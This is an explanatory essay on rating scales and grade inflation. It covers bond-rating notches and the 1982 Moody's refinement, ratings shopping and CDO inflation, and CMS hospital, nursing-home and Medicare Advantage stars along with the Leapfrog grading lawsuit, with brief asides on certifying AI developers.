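The most important cutoff separates "investment grade" bonds, rated Baa3 or BBB− and above, from "high-yield" or "junk" bonds, rated Ba1 or BB+ and below. US bank regulators have written ratings into their rules since the 1930s, and securities and insurance regulators later did the same. CertFuel's *Bond ratings*, a study guide for US finance exams, explains that many pension funds, insurers and banks are not allowed to hold bonds below this cutoff, so a one-notch downgrade from BBB− can force them to sell and push the price down sharply. For an investor under such a rule, a scale with two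 dozen tiers works much like pass/fail.

### The day Moody's added ten tiers

On April 26, 1982, Moody's split each of its five grades from Aa to B into three notches, which took the scale from nine tiers to nineteen. According to *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes* (Liu, Seyyed and Smith, 1999), this was the agency's first refinement in 73 years.

It is hard to measure how investors respond to an ordinary downgrade, because an agency usually downgrades a company that is in trouble, and investors may be reacting to the trouble instead. *The Information Value of Bond Ratings* (Kliger and Sarig, 2000) uses the 1982 refinement because it avoided this problem. Moody's refined the ratings of all the bonds at once and without warning, and the issuers' risks had not changed. Any price changes therefore happened because investors had learned what Moody's already thought.

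Bond investors, like the insurer setting premiums, can use every extra tier, and the sums are large enough for slight differences to matter. The refinement therefore mattered more than the formula for evenly spread quality suggests. By that formula, nine equal tiers already remove 98.8% of the variance, and nineteen remove 99.7%.

Kliger and Sarig compared the notch each issuer received with what investors had expected. When the notch was better than expected, the company's debt rose in value and its shares fell. When it was worse, the opposite happened. The company's total value didn't change.

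Good news about a company's credit can hurt its shareholders. Suppose a company owes 80 and will end up worth either 70 or 130, with equal chances. Its lenders get 70 or 80, an average of 75, and its shareholders get 0 or 50, an average of 25. A safer company with the same debt will be worth 90 or 110, also with equal chances. Its lenders always get 80, and its shareholders get 10 or 30, an average of 20. Both companies are worth 100 on average. Investors who can't tell them apart value the debt of each at 77.5 and the shares at 22.5. If a new rating notch then identifies the safer company, its debt rises to 80 and its shares fall to 20.

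Kliger and Sarig also checked share options, whose prices depend on how much traders expect the share price to swing. The expected swings shrank when a notch was better than traders had anticipated and grew when it was worse. So traders in all three markets treated the notches as news about risk.

*Information asymmetry and firms' credit market access* (Tang, 2009) followed the companies for longer. Borrowing costs fell for companies placed in a higher notch than their old grade implied, relative to those placed in a lower one. They also issued more debt, relied more on debt compared with shares, invested more, built up less cash and grew faster. Liu and colleagues found a statistically significant change in yields, the annual return investors demand, on the bonds Moody's had in effect marked down.

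Under the broad grades, an A bond could be nearly as safe as an Aa or nearly as risky as a Baa, and investors had worked out only part of the difference for themselves. Tang found that a company's borrowing cost before the refinement partly predicted which way its rating would go. Suppose lenders with full information would charge the strongest, middle and weakest A companies 80, 100 and 120 basis points above the government's rate. If their own research reveals half the difference, they charge 90, 100 and 110. The strongest company then overpays by 10 basis points, which is $200,000 a year on $200 million of debt, and the weakest underpays by the same amount.

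The experiment probably understates the value of notches. S&P had added its plus and minus signs in 1974, so investors already had finer grades from one agency for many of the same companies. The 1982 price changes measure only what a second set of notches added.

Investors still pay attention to single notches. Livingston and Zhou (2019), in *Split Bond Ratings and Information Opacity Premiums*, studied new corporate bonds that Moody's and S&P rated differently. Issuers of these bonds paid 7 basis points more on average than issuers of similar risk whose ratings matched. The premium was 5 basis points for a one-notch disagreement, 15 for two notches and 20 for three, and it was higher in recessions.

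Disagreements of this size suggest that a rating's measurement error is close to one notch. The test theory convention of placing levels three measurement errors apart would then allow only the letter grades. Bond investors evidently find finer distinctions useful anyway, perhaps because they hold many bonds and can tolerate being wrong about any one of them.

### Two defences of coarse ratings

If finer grades inform investors, it is puzzling that agencies don't publish default probabilities. One possible explanation is that vagueness brings in more fees, as it does for the monopoly certifier in Lizzeri's model. Economists have also proposed explanations in which coarse ratings do some good.

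Goel and Thakor (2015), in *Information reliability and welfare*, assume that a rating agency cares about both investors and the issuers who pay it, and that investors can't check its evidence. The agency would like to inflate ratings somewhat, but it prefers an honest rating to a very inflated one. Broad tiers can keep it honest because moving an issuer up even one tier would inflate the rating more than the agency wants.

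In Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of unverifiable advice, the number of believable tiers depends on how much the adviser wants to exaggerate. Suppose bond quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the rating agency has a bias of 0.1, meaning it wants investors to believe that each bond is 0.1 better than it is. If it published exact scores, it would add 0.1 to each, investors would learn to subtract 0.1, the agency would add more, and the scores would soon mean nothing. Suppose it instead uses two tiers with the cutoff at 0.3. Investors then value a bond in the lower tier at 0.15 and one in the upper tier at 0.65. For a bond at 0.25, the agency would like investors to believe 0.35. The lower tier's value is 0.20 too low and the upper tier's is 0.30 too high, so the agency honestly awards the lower tier. With a bias of 0.1, no scale with three tiers would be believable. A bias of 0.05 allows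 three tiers, and a bias of 0.02 allows five.

The 1982 evidence counts against this defence, at least as an account of the scale Moody's used before the refinement. If nine tiers had been the most that investors could trust, the new notches would have flattered issuers without informing investors, and prices would not have responded, but investors believed them. The theory could still explain why the agencies stopped at about two dozen tiers. Goel and Thakor also show that competition between agencies can make ratings coarser, which is unwelcome for anyone who hopes it will make them finer.

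A related model, *Seller paid Ratings* (2022), finds that precise ratings are feasible only if the seller's payments to the rater are public. When payments are secret, ratings become coarse and investors lose information, even though the investors are rational and the ratings aren't inflated. If that is right, a certifier that wants readers to trust fine grades should publish its fees.

Biswas and colleagues make a stronger case for coarse ratings, arguing that they are better than exact ones even if the agency is completely honest. Their argument depends on some companies being worth financing only if they work to reduce their own risk. Suppose a project costs $100 and pays $150 if it succeeds. Good companies succeed 95% of the time. Middling ones succeed 60% of the time, or 85% if they spend $9 on an effort that lenders can't observe. There are as many good companies as middling ones, and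 the agency screens out a large group of bad companies.

With exact ratings, a lender who expected a middling company to make the effort would ask for 100/0.85, or about $118, in repayment. That would leave the company $32 if its project succeeded. The effort raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points, which is worth about $8 to the company, less than the $9 cost. So the company doesn't make the effort, its project is worth only $90 on average, and nobody lends to it.

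If good and middling companies share one tier and all do their best, 90% of them succeed, and lenders ask each for about $111. A company that succeeds keeps about $39, and a quarter of that is $9.72, so the effort is worthwhile. The middling company gets its loan and creates $18.50 of value after subtracting the cost of its effort. Good companies pay for this, because they would owe only $105 under exact ratings.

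The arrangement is fragile. A fee above $2.60 would raise the debt so much that the effort would no longer be worthwhile. Sharing a tier also costs each good company $5.56 on average, so a rival agency that could identify good companies for less would lure them away. Biswas and colleagues conclude that when precise information is cheap, the market supplies exact ratings although society would be better off with coarse ones. They suggest that a regulator cap the fees. Actual fees, at 6 to 8 cents per $100, are far too low to deter the companies in this example from making the effort, so a rival would be the greater threat.

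Tang's results for 1982 partly fit the model, since companies that moved down invested less than those that moved up. But comparing the two groups can't show whether investment rose or fell overall, because gains in one group may have offset losses in the other. Kliger and Sarig provide more direct evidence. In the model, a middling company's total value falls when it loses the protection of a broad tier. They found that worse-than-expected notches moved value from lenders to shareholders without changing the total. That is some evidence against a large effect, though their companies were big enough to have traded bonds and shares, and a new notch rarely shuts such a company out of borrowing altogether.

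Huang and Winton (2017) also defend coarse ratings, in a setting where borrowers are tempted not to repay and can lose a good rating. For AI, the argument from effort is probably the most interesting of these. A broad "acceptable" tier could encourage a middling developer to invest in safety, but only if developers in that tier do the work, and the grade doesn't show whether they do.

### Competition and the triple-A tranches

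Coarse ratings, which Biswas and colleagues describe as vague but right on average, differ from inflated ratings, which are too high on average.

Fitch, once much smaller than Moody's and S&P, expanded from the 1990s on. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries by Fitch's share of their ratings. Where that share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings. Their ratings also tracked bond yields less closely and predicted default less well, which suggests that the companies hadn't simply become safer.

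Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute this. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in ways the comparison missed, and when they controlled for such differences, they found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings. Competition did raise standards, however, in the rating of insurance companies, where A.M. Best had been the only rater until S&P entered. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012) found that S&P demanded more for an equivalent grade, and that the insurers that bought its ratings were mostly the better ones within each of A.M. Best's tiers. Those insurers had a reason to pay for a second rating because A.M. Best's tiers grouped them with weaker firms.

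The evidence of inflation is much stronger for collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO is a pool of debts, often mortgage bonds before 2008, whose income the arranger divides among several classes of investor. The senior class, or tranche, gets paid first, so it can be much safer than the debts in the pool. The rating agency uses a model to estimate how large that tranche can be and still deserve AAA. If the model supports a $65 million AAA tranche in a $100 million pool but the agency allows $75 million, $10 million of riskier claims sell at AAA prices.

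Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading rating agency often allowed larger AAA tranches than its main model supported. The usual determinants of credit risk didn't explain these adjustments well. The increases were largest for the CDOs with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, and CDOs with larger increases were later downgraded more severely. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met the agency's own default-risk standard for AA but not for AAA.

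Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated Aaa in 2006, according to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report. In February 2013 the Justice Department sued S&P, alleging that S&P had played down the risks of mortgage securities and CDOs because it wanted revenue and market share.

Biswas and colleagues read Griffin and Tang's findings as support for their model, in which agencies group middling borrowers with good ones during a boom and separate them in a downturn. This reading seems too generous to the agencies. The downgrades show that the AAA group was much worse than its label implied, and a better rating can't improve a tranche of mortgages that have already been made.

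Inflated ratings can also change what companies do. Harford, Martos-Vila and Rhodes-Kropf (2015), in *Corporate Financial Policies in Overvalued Credit Markets*, found that companies with overly optimistic ratings issued more debt and spent about 75% of the extra money this raised on capital investment and cash acquisitions. *Credit Rating Inflation and Firms' Investments* gives a theoretical reason to worry about such spending. In its model, an agency that gives high ratings to more firms lets some of them gamble on risky projects in the hope of recovering.

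### Buying the best of several opinions

Published ratings can be too high even when every agency is unbiased. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) considers honest agencies that make independent errors, and an issuer who sees their ratings before choosing which to publish. Buyers take the published rating at face value. The agencies nearly agree about a simple bond, so the issuer gains little by seeking several ratings, but their ratings of a complex security differ widely, and the highest is much too favourable. Ratings inflation can therefore rise because products have become more complicated, even if no agency has become less honest.

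The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose each rating equals the true quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The better of two ratings is their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two is unbiased. The gap is the size of a normal variable with standard deviation √2σ, and its mean is

√2σ × √(2/π) = 2σ/√π.

If rating errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, publishing only the better of two ratings inflates the result by σ/√π, or 0.56σ, on average. Publishing the best of three inflates it by 3σ/(2√π), or 0.85σ. The same calculation applies to an AI developer that commissions three independent safety evaluations and publishes only the best.

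Shopping matters more to an issuer that needs to clear a particular cutoff. A bond whose true quality lies one σ below the investment-grade line has a 16% chance of clearing it with one rating, 29% with two to choose from, and 40% with three.

Publishing fewer tiers doesn't change the average inflation if bonds are spread evenly along the scale. Suppose σ is one notch and each letter contains three notches. When agencies publish notches, picking the better of two ratings raises the average bond by 0.56 notches. When they publish only letters, it raises the average by 0.19 letters, which is also 0.56 notches. With only letters, however, most issuers gain nothing from shopping, while a minority near the cutoffs gain a whole letter, so issuers near a cutoff have a much stronger reason to shop.

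Buyers could correct for the bias if they knew how many ratings an issuer had sought, but they usually see only the published ones. The buyers in Skreta and Veldkamp's model make no correction, and in the theory, ratings shopping can fool buyers only if at least some of them behave this way.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, add agencies that may lie. An issuer can see the proposed rating and decline to buy it, so an honest agency risks losing the fee. A lie may damage the agency's reputation if the security later defaults. Lying is profitable when many investors are trusting and the expected damage to reputation is small, and both are more likely in a boom. A second agency can make matters worse in this model because the issuer can buy a rating there instead. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro favour charging issuers upfront, before they know the rating, and disclosing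 every rating that an agency produces. Upfront fees remove the agency's reward for a flattering rating, and disclosure prevents the issuer from hiding ratings it dislikes.

In the summer of 2008 the three main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to charge upfront. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) shows why this may not be enough. A certifier that charges a fixed upfront fee still wants future applicants, and the weaker ones avoid a certifier known to be accurate. Suppose equal numbers of good and bad products apply, buyers value a good product at 1 and a bad one at 0, and applying costs 0.2. If the certifier catches three-quarters of the bad products, 80% of those that pass are good, so a product that passes sells for 0.8. The seller of a bad product has a one-in-four chance of getting that price, so its expected revenue is 0.2, exactly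 the fee. If the certifier were any more accurate, some of these sellers would stop applying and it would lose their fees.

In the full model, better accuracy also attracts good sellers, so the certifier's profit is highest at an intermediate level of accuracy. Competition improves accuracy if each seller can hold only one certificate, because good sellers choose the more reputable certifier. When sellers can hold several, as bond issuers do, the certifiers share customers, and each has even less reason to be accurate than a monopolist.

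### Private ratings and insurers' capital

The newest version of the problem is in private credit, which is mostly loans that investment funds make directly to companies. US life insurers have bought a great deal of it. The capital an insurer must hold against an investment depends on the investment's rating, and many of these investments have a private rating, which the agency shows to the issuer and the investors but doesn't publish. Outsiders can't compare the rating with a market price, and insurers, who might otherwise object to an inflated rating, can hold less capital because of it.

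In 2025 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators set common standards, published a report comparing private ratings of about a hundred securities with its own analysts' assessments. The private ratings were about 2.7 notches higher on average. The NAIC later took the report off its website to revise it, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements also warned that smaller agencies' commercial incentives could lead to inflated ratings of this kind of debt.

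Honest disagreement and shopping alone could explain a gap of that size only if the agencies' errors were large. If the NAIC's analysts are right on average, σ would have to be 4.8 notches for the best of two ratings to be 2.7 notches too high, or 3.2 notches for the best of three. Two agencies with errors that large would typically disagree by three and a half to five and a half notches. That is a lot, even for private loans, which are harder to judge than public bonds. It is more likely that the agencies involved use easier standards than the NAIC's analysts, that the analysts are too strict, or both.

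In 2021, life insurers' capital requirements went from six classes of bond to twenty. The requirements now follow risk more closely, and an investment just below a cutoff requires only slightly more capital than one just above it. But almost every notch of ratings inflation now saves an insurer some capital, whereas before the change a notch saved capital only if it crossed one of five cutoffs. The NAIC has dealt with inflation separately, by allowing its analysts from January 2026 to challenge a rating that differs from their own assessment by three notches or more.

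### Separating the tiers from the line and the fee

Investors react to ratings even when no rule depends on them. Moody's 1909 grades had no regulatory role, and investors could have worked out most of them from public information. Yet *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2024) found that yields rose on bonds that Moody had graded lower than their market prices implied. The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed substantially on the bonds he rated, which suggests that traders were less afraid of dealing with someone better informed.

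Crossing the investment-grade line also moves a bond's price when there is no news. In *Bond Ratings Matter*, Chen, Lookman and colleagues (2012) studied a change to the Lehman Brothers bond indexes, which many fund managers followed. Lehman had treated a bond as junk if either Moody's or S&P did. In 2005 it added Fitch's rating and began using the middle of the three. Some bonds became investment grade under Lehman's definition without any agency changing its rating. These bonds had unusual returns and trading, whether or not they entered the investment-grade index.

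The new rule also shows that changing how ratings are combined can raise them even when no issuer shops for a better one. If all three agencies are honest and equally accurate, the lower of two ratings is 0.56σ too low on average and the middle of three is unbiased, so the change raised the average bond's rating by 0.56σ.

Regulatory cutoffs can inflate ratings even when investors aren't fooled. Liu and Wang (2019), in *How Do Regulations Affect Credit Rating?*, counted 180 upgrades and two downgrades among 657 Chinese banks from 2015 to 2017, while China's economic growth was slowing. Most of the upgrades didn't lower borrowing costs as much as a higher rating should, which suggests that investors didn't trust them. The exceptions were upgrades to AAA and AA+, the two grades that carried significant regulatory advantages. Liu and Wang conclude that the rules were a primary cause of the inflation.

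In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the US Congress ordered federal regulators to remove ratings from their rules. *De-regulating Markets for Financial Information* (Kurlat and Veldkamp, 2011) examines how removing them could leave everyone with less information. Without a requirement, investors may choose not to buy ratings because market prices already reveal part of what other investors know, and issuers may choose not to pay for them because they expect investors to.

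The effect of the fee is clearest in the 1970s. Moody's began charging corporate issuers in 1970, while S&P relied on investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, and rose to match them once S&P did so too. S&P also added its plus and minus signs in 1974, but splitting letters into notches gives no obvious reason for ratings to rise on average, so the fee is the likelier cause.

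Issuers' money also seems to affect who gets ahead inside an agency. In *Analyst Promotions within Credit Rating Agencies*, Kisgen, Nickerson and colleagues (2018) traced the careers of Moody's analysts. Accurate analysts were more likely to be promoted, but those who downgraded companies more often, or rated them lower than a statistical model predicted, were less likely to be promoted and more likely to leave. Moody's apparently wanted both accurate ratings and contented clients.

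The 1982 refinement changed the number of tiers but not the other two causes. Issuers were already paying, and the line between Baa and Ba stayed where it was, so the extra information came from the notches themselves. Inflation is harder to link to the number of tiers, in either direction. The agencies graded CDOs and corporate bonds on the same scale and charged the issuers of both, yet the collapse of AAA ratings was largely confined to mortgage securities and CDOs. Those products were more complex, and a few large banks arranged many of them and could take their business elsewhere. Having twenty or so tiers didn't prevent inflation, but there is little sign that it caused it. No major agency has merged its notches back into letters, so the bond market offers no direct evidence on whether fewer tiers would have meant less inflation.

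## Hospital and nursing-home stars: many measures in one grade

A bond rating concerns only the chance of repayment, but a hospital grade has to combine many measures. A hospital may be good at keeping heart patients alive and bad at preventing infections, so whoever grades it must decide how far one makes up for the other. The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal Medicare insurance programme for older people, has made that decision publicly since 2016, when it began awarding hospitals one to five stars. It also gives stars to nursing homes and private Medicare plans, and both schemes have had trouble with rating inflation.

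### From 52 measures to five stars

The 2026 hospital ratings draw on 52 measures, including death rates, infections that patients catch in hospital and answers to patient surveys. To combine them, CMS first standardises each measure by subtracting the average across hospitals from a hospital's result and dividing by the standard deviation, according to its *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026). A score of +1 means one standard deviation better than average, whether the measure is of deaths or minutes in a waiting room.

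CMS averages these scores within five groups: mortality (M), safety of care (S), readmissions (R), patient experience (P), and timely and effective care (T). It standardises the group scores in turn and takes a weighted average, so a hospital's summary score is

0.22 × (M + S + R + P) + 0.12 × T.

A hospital gets a star rating only if it has at least three measures in each of at least three groups, one of which must be mortality or safety. CMS then compares it only with hospitals that have enough measures in the same number of groups. Of the 3,203 hospitals CMS rated in 2026, 71% had enough measures in all five groups, 23% in four and 6% in three. Most of the big urban hospitals had enough in all five, while those with enough in only three were mainly small rural hospitals.

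Within each peer group, k-means clustering sets the cutoffs. It sorts the summary scores into five clusters so that the squared distances between the scores and their cluster's average add up to as little as possible, which leaves readers with the least variance within the tiers. If the scores are normally distributed, the cutoffs fall 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations either side of the average, so 30% of hospitals get three stars, 24% each get two and four, and 11% each get one and five. The real distribution is close to that, with 31% to 33% of hospitals getting three stars in 2025 and 2026. But these cutoffs are best only for a reader who cares about the summary score itself, and a patient choosing where to have a hip replaced may care about only a few of the 52 measures.

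### Making up for poor safety

Because the summary score is an average, a hospital can compensate for a bad result in one group with good results elsewhere. Suppose a hospital scores −1.5 on safety, which puts it in roughly the worst 7%, but +1 on mortality, readmissions and patient experience, and +0.5 on timely care. Its summary score is

0.22 × (1 − 1.5 + 1 + 1) + 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.39.

If the five group scores are normally distributed and unrelated, the standard deviation of the summary score is √(4 × 0.22² + 0.12²), or 0.456. The hospital is therefore 0.86 standard deviations above average, well within the four-star range.

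A hospital at the edge of the worst quarter on safety (−0.67) could get four stars by scoring 0.41 on each of the other groups, a level that about a third of hospitals reach in any one group. For five stars, it would need about 0.92 on each.

Patient experience and mortality each count for 22% of the score, so a hospital can offset a result one standard deviation worse on mortality with one that is one standard deviation better on patient experience. Standardising allows measures in different units to be combined, but it scales each measure by how much hospitals differ on it, which may not match how much patients care about it. If hospitals barely differ on a serious harm, a small absolute difference in that harm can move the score as much as a large difference in something trivial.

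Missing data can hide a weakness. When a hospital has no score for a group, CMS spreads that group's weight over the others in proportion to their own weights, which amounts to assuming the hospital would have scored its average across the other groups on the missing one. If the example hospital had treated too few patients for CMS to measure its safety, its summary score would have been 0.72/0.78, or 0.92. That would earn five stars under the cutoffs above, although the hospital would probably have been in a different peer group with its own cutoffs.

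CMS has adopted a two-stage limit on this kind of compensation. In the 2026 ratings, a hospital in the lowest quarter on safety could get at most four stars. From 2027, CMS instead deducts one star from every hospital in that quarter that has more than one star. Both rules apply only to hospitals with at least three safety measures.

The cap affected only 15 hospitals in 2026, because few hospitals with poor safety do well enough on everything else to reach five stars. The deduction will affect many more. Using 2024 data, CMS estimated that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals, while the deduction would have lowered the ratings of 459 (16%), according to Mondaq.

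Some hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, however safe hospitals become. CMS acknowledges that a hospital could lose a star even though its overall performance had improved. It defends using a quartile by arguing that none of its safety measures is close to the point where nearly all hospitals do well. The rule also adds a new cutoff. A hospital just below it loses a whole star and one just above it loses nothing, even though their summary scores may be almost identical.

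The deduction also makes the stars harder to interpret. A hospital with three stars in 2027 may be middling overall, or it may have earned four stars and lost one for poor safety. CMS also said it would not publish which hospitals the 2026 cap affected. A separate safety grade would tell patients who care most about safety more, and it would not require lowering any hospital's overall rating.

### How far the middle stars can be trusted

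Among hospitals that CMS rated in both 2025 and 2026, about 53% kept the same star rating, 29% rose and 18% fell. If CMS had assigned stars at random each year, in the proportions that k-means clustering gives for normally distributed scores, about 23% would have kept the same rating. A 53% match corresponds to a correlation of about 0.83 between the two years' summary scores.

If care hadn't changed and the errors in the two years were independent, that correlation would be the reliability of the rating, and the test theory formula would give about three levels instead of five. This estimate is rough because real changes in care and CMS's 2026 changes to the measures make the rating look less reliable than it is. But some measures pool patients from several years, so part of the error carries over from one year to the next and makes the rating look more reliable than it is.

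Even so, the middle stars carry some information. With a reliability of 0.83, a random four-star hospital would have a higher true summary score than a three-star hospital in the same peer group about 86% of the time. All else being equal, someone choosing between the two would do well to take the four-star one.

It is harder to establish whether patients at a hospital with more stars are more likely to survive. The best-known study, by Wang and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (2016), compared deaths and readmissions across hospitals with different numbers of stars. Five-star hospitals had the lowest death rate within 30 days, a little under 10%, and one-star hospitals had the highest, a little over 11%. The rates for the three middle tiers fell between these and were close together. Readmissions also fell as stars rose. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of a difference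 between one and five stars than between two and three or three and four.

Wang and colleagues' study, however, came out before the first overall ratings and examined earlier stars that CMS based only on patient surveys. Its result is more impressive in one way, because deaths were not an input to those stars. Deaths and readmissions now make up 44% of the overall star, so a finding that hospitals with more overall stars have fewer deaths would partly reflect how CMS calculates the stars. A fair test of the current stars would have to use later patients, or outcomes that CMS leaves out of the score.

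A hospital's star rating can also change because CMS changes its method. CMS used to set each measure's weight within its group using a statistical model, based on how closely the measures were correlated. In July 2018 it calculated new stars, showed them to hospitals in confidence, and then decided not to publish them. CMS explained in *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Period* that it wanted to investigate the changes some hospitals had seen. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago, for example, would have dropped from five stars to three, largely because the model had moved most of the weight within the safety group from one measure to another.

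CMS replaced the model with simple averages and introduced peer groups in 2021, according to the AAMC, the association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals. The new method is easier to follow, but a hospital's star rating still depends on which hospitals it is compared with. CMS told hospitals that year that their stars could change even if their performance stayed the same.

For the 2026 ratings, CMS added a measure of deaths among older Medicare patients with almost any condition. This gave many hospitals the third mortality measure they needed to count as having reported on mortality. That alone moved 257 hospitals from the smallest peer group to the middle one and 58 from the middle one to the largest. The share of hospitals in the middle group with four or five stars rose from 31% to 43%, while the share in the smallest group with one or two stars rose from 21% to 31%. Care may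 also have changed, but a hospital could be compared with a different set of hospitals without treating any patient differently.

### Nursing homes that supplied their own figures

Nursing-home stars are about seven years older than hospital stars. They start from state inspectors' findings, and CMS then adds or subtracts stars for staffing levels and for measures of residents' health, such as how many have pressure sores. Inspection grades can't drift upwards, because CMS gives five stars to the best 10% of homes in each state and one star to the worst 20%. For years the staffing and health grades had no such quota and relied on figures that the homes reported themselves.

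*The New York Times* reported in 2014 that the share of nursing homes with four or five stars had risen from 37% in 2009 to nearly half in 2013. Better care could explain some of that, so Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Winning at All Costs*, compared the ratings of Californian homes with their financial records and with evidence the homes hadn't supplied. They found that profits went up with stars, which gave homes a motive to inflate their self-reported scores, and that real improvement could not explain all of the rise in those scores.

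CMS first responded by raising the cutoffs for the health measures in February 2015. Nearly a third of homes lost a star in their overall rating, though their residents' health had not changed. The new cutoffs lowered accurate grades along with inflated ones, and homes still reported their own figures.

CMS made a bigger change to its staffing data. Homes had been reporting their staffing for the two weeks before an inspection, and in April 2018 CMS began using payroll records that cover every day. Kaiser Health News found that seven in ten homes had lower staffing under the new method, by 12% on average. False reporting may explain some of the difference, but a home that brought in extra staff when it expected inspectors could have filled in the old form truthfully. That July, CMS gave its lowest staffing rating to about one home in eleven because those homes had gone too many days without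 a registered nurse or hadn't provided records that CMS could verify.

Adding or removing tiers would not have fixed this. As with ratings shopping, coarser tiers only concentrate the temptation on those just below a cutoff. CMS has solved the problem for staffing but only reduced it elsewhere, because many of the health measures still rely on homes' own assessments of their residents. AI developers who supply their own test results to a certifier would be in a similar position to nursing homes before 2018.

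### The four-star bonus

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that the government pays to cover people who would otherwise have ordinary Medicare. CMS rates them from one to five stars in half-star steps, which makes nine tiers, but the four-star cutoff matters far more than the others. Since 2012, plans with at least four stars have received a bonus, usually a 5% increase in the benchmark that CMS uses to set their payments. KFF, a health policy research organisation, estimated the 2025 bonuses at $12.7 billion or more.

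CMS rounds a continuous score to the nearest half star, so the cutoff for four stars is 3.75. If the benchmark is $1,100 a month per member, moving from 3.74 to 3.75 raises it by $55, or $66 million a year for a plan with 100,000 members. The plan could receive most of that money and spend it on extra benefits to attract customers. In 2024 UnitedHealthcare sued over its rating because of how CMS had scored a single test call to one of its call centres, and won.

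In 2009, about 17% of members were in plans with four or more stars. That share rose to 71% in the 2016 ratings and about 90% in the 2022 ratings. Pandemic rules helped raise the 2022 figure by letting plans use the better of two years' results on many measures. Some of the earlier rise probably reflected real improvement, since the bonus also rewards plans for vaccinating and screening more people.

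Part of it, however, came from insurers merging contracts. CMS awards stars to contracts, each of which can cover several plans. Suppose an insurer has one contract with four stars and 50,000 members and another with three stars and 100,000 members. It could move everyone into the first contract and collect the bonus for all 150,000 people without improving anyone's care. Congress mostly stopped this in 2018 by requiring CMS to average the ratings of merged contracts, weighted by membership. In this example, the average is 3.33, which rounds to three and a half stars and earns no bonus.

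CMS also reset the cutoffs. It uses clustering for most of the measures behind these stars too, and a few plans with very poor results could form their own bottom cluster, which lowered the other cutoffs. Beginning with the 2024 ratings, CMS removes extreme outliers before clustering, and the cutoffs for many measures rose. It also limits how far most cutoffs can move in a year, to give plans some warning. The share of members in plans with at least four stars fell to about 62% in the 2025 ratings and was about 64% in the 2026 ratings.

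CMS uses clustering to rate both hospitals and plans, but hospital stars have not drifted the way plan stars have. One reason may be that CMS clusters hospitals' final scores, so the cutoffs rise when all hospitals improve together. For plans, it clusters the scores on each measure, averages the resulting stars, and compares the average with a fixed cutoff of 3.75. Money probably matters at least as much, since no payment of comparable size depends on a hospital getting its fourth star.

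### Grading hospitals that decline to report

The Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit founded in 2000, cannot require hospitals to submit data as CMS can. Since 2012 it has given general hospitals a safety grade of A, B, C, D or F, and it now does so twice a year. Each grade uses up to 22 measures, which come partly from CMS and partly from Leapfrog's own voluntary survey. Leapfrog grades hospitals whether or not they want to be graded, and its handling of those that don't respond to the survey has led to a court case.

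The dispute concerns four measures: computerised prescribing, bar-code checks on medication, specialist staffing in intensive care, and hand hygiene. Until 2024, when a hospital had no recent score on one of these, Leapfrog usually gave it the average for similar hospitals, so a hospital that would have scored below that average could gain by not reporting. In the autumn of 2024, Leapfrog began filling most of the gaps with the lowest score any participating hospital had received on that measure. No participating hospital had the lowest score on all four.

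The four disputed measures also counted for more in the grade of a hospital that skipped the survey. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026), measures of hospitals' practices make up half of the grade. For a participant, that half consists of 15 points from CMS data, 24 from the four disputed measures and 11 from three others in the survey. For non-participants, Leapfrog left those three out and spread their 11 points among the rest, so the weight of the four disputed measures rose to 24 × 50/39, or about 31%.

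Filled-in scores can change a hospital's grade. Leapfrog standardises its measures much as CMS does and adds them up on a scale where the average is about 3. A hospital whose filled-in scores average two standard deviations below the mean loses 0.62 points compared with a hospital given average ones. In autumn 2026, the lowest A and the highest F were only 1.37 points apart.

Five Florida hospitals owned by Tenet Healthcare had stopped taking part during the pandemic, when, according to one of their chief executives, they needed the staff elsewhere. In spring 2024, three had a C and two had a D. That autumn, all five had a D or an F. They sued in April 2025, arguing that the grades misled the public.

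Leapfrog Group replied that its survey is free and that declining it doesn't automatically lower a grade, since more than 400 other hospitals declined in spring 2025 and still got better grades than these five. It also had a sensible reason for the change. Sellers with bad results are more likely to keep quiet, as the unraveling argument predicts, and giving them an average score rewards them for it. But that argument justifies the worst possible score only if reporting takes little money or effort and there is no innocent reason for silence. A hospital survey during a pandemic doesn't meet those conditions well.

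Judge Donald Middlebrooks ruled for the hospitals on March 6, 2026. He found that the change had no scientific basis and was unfair and deceptive under Florida's consumer protection law. Leapfrog's expert panel had discussed ways of handling missing data but never voted on the new method, and one member had called the heavier penalty "a simple business decision" in an email. The judge ordered Leapfrog to remove the five hospitals' grades and to warn readers about the earlier ones.

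Leapfrog included the penalty for declining its survey in the grade, so a reader who sees an F can't tell whether patients came to harm or the hospital didn't fill in a form. Leapfrog could have published the measured results with a note that the hospital had declined the survey, and readers could have decided for themselves what that meant.

Leapfrog went further than the court required by withdrawing grades from all of the roughly 450 hospitals that had skipped its last two surveys. Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores* reports that the number of Ds fell from 224 to 55 and the number of Fs from 22 to 5, while the number of As hardly changed. Some hospitals had improved, but most of the old low grades had evidently gone to hospitals that didn't take part in the surveys.

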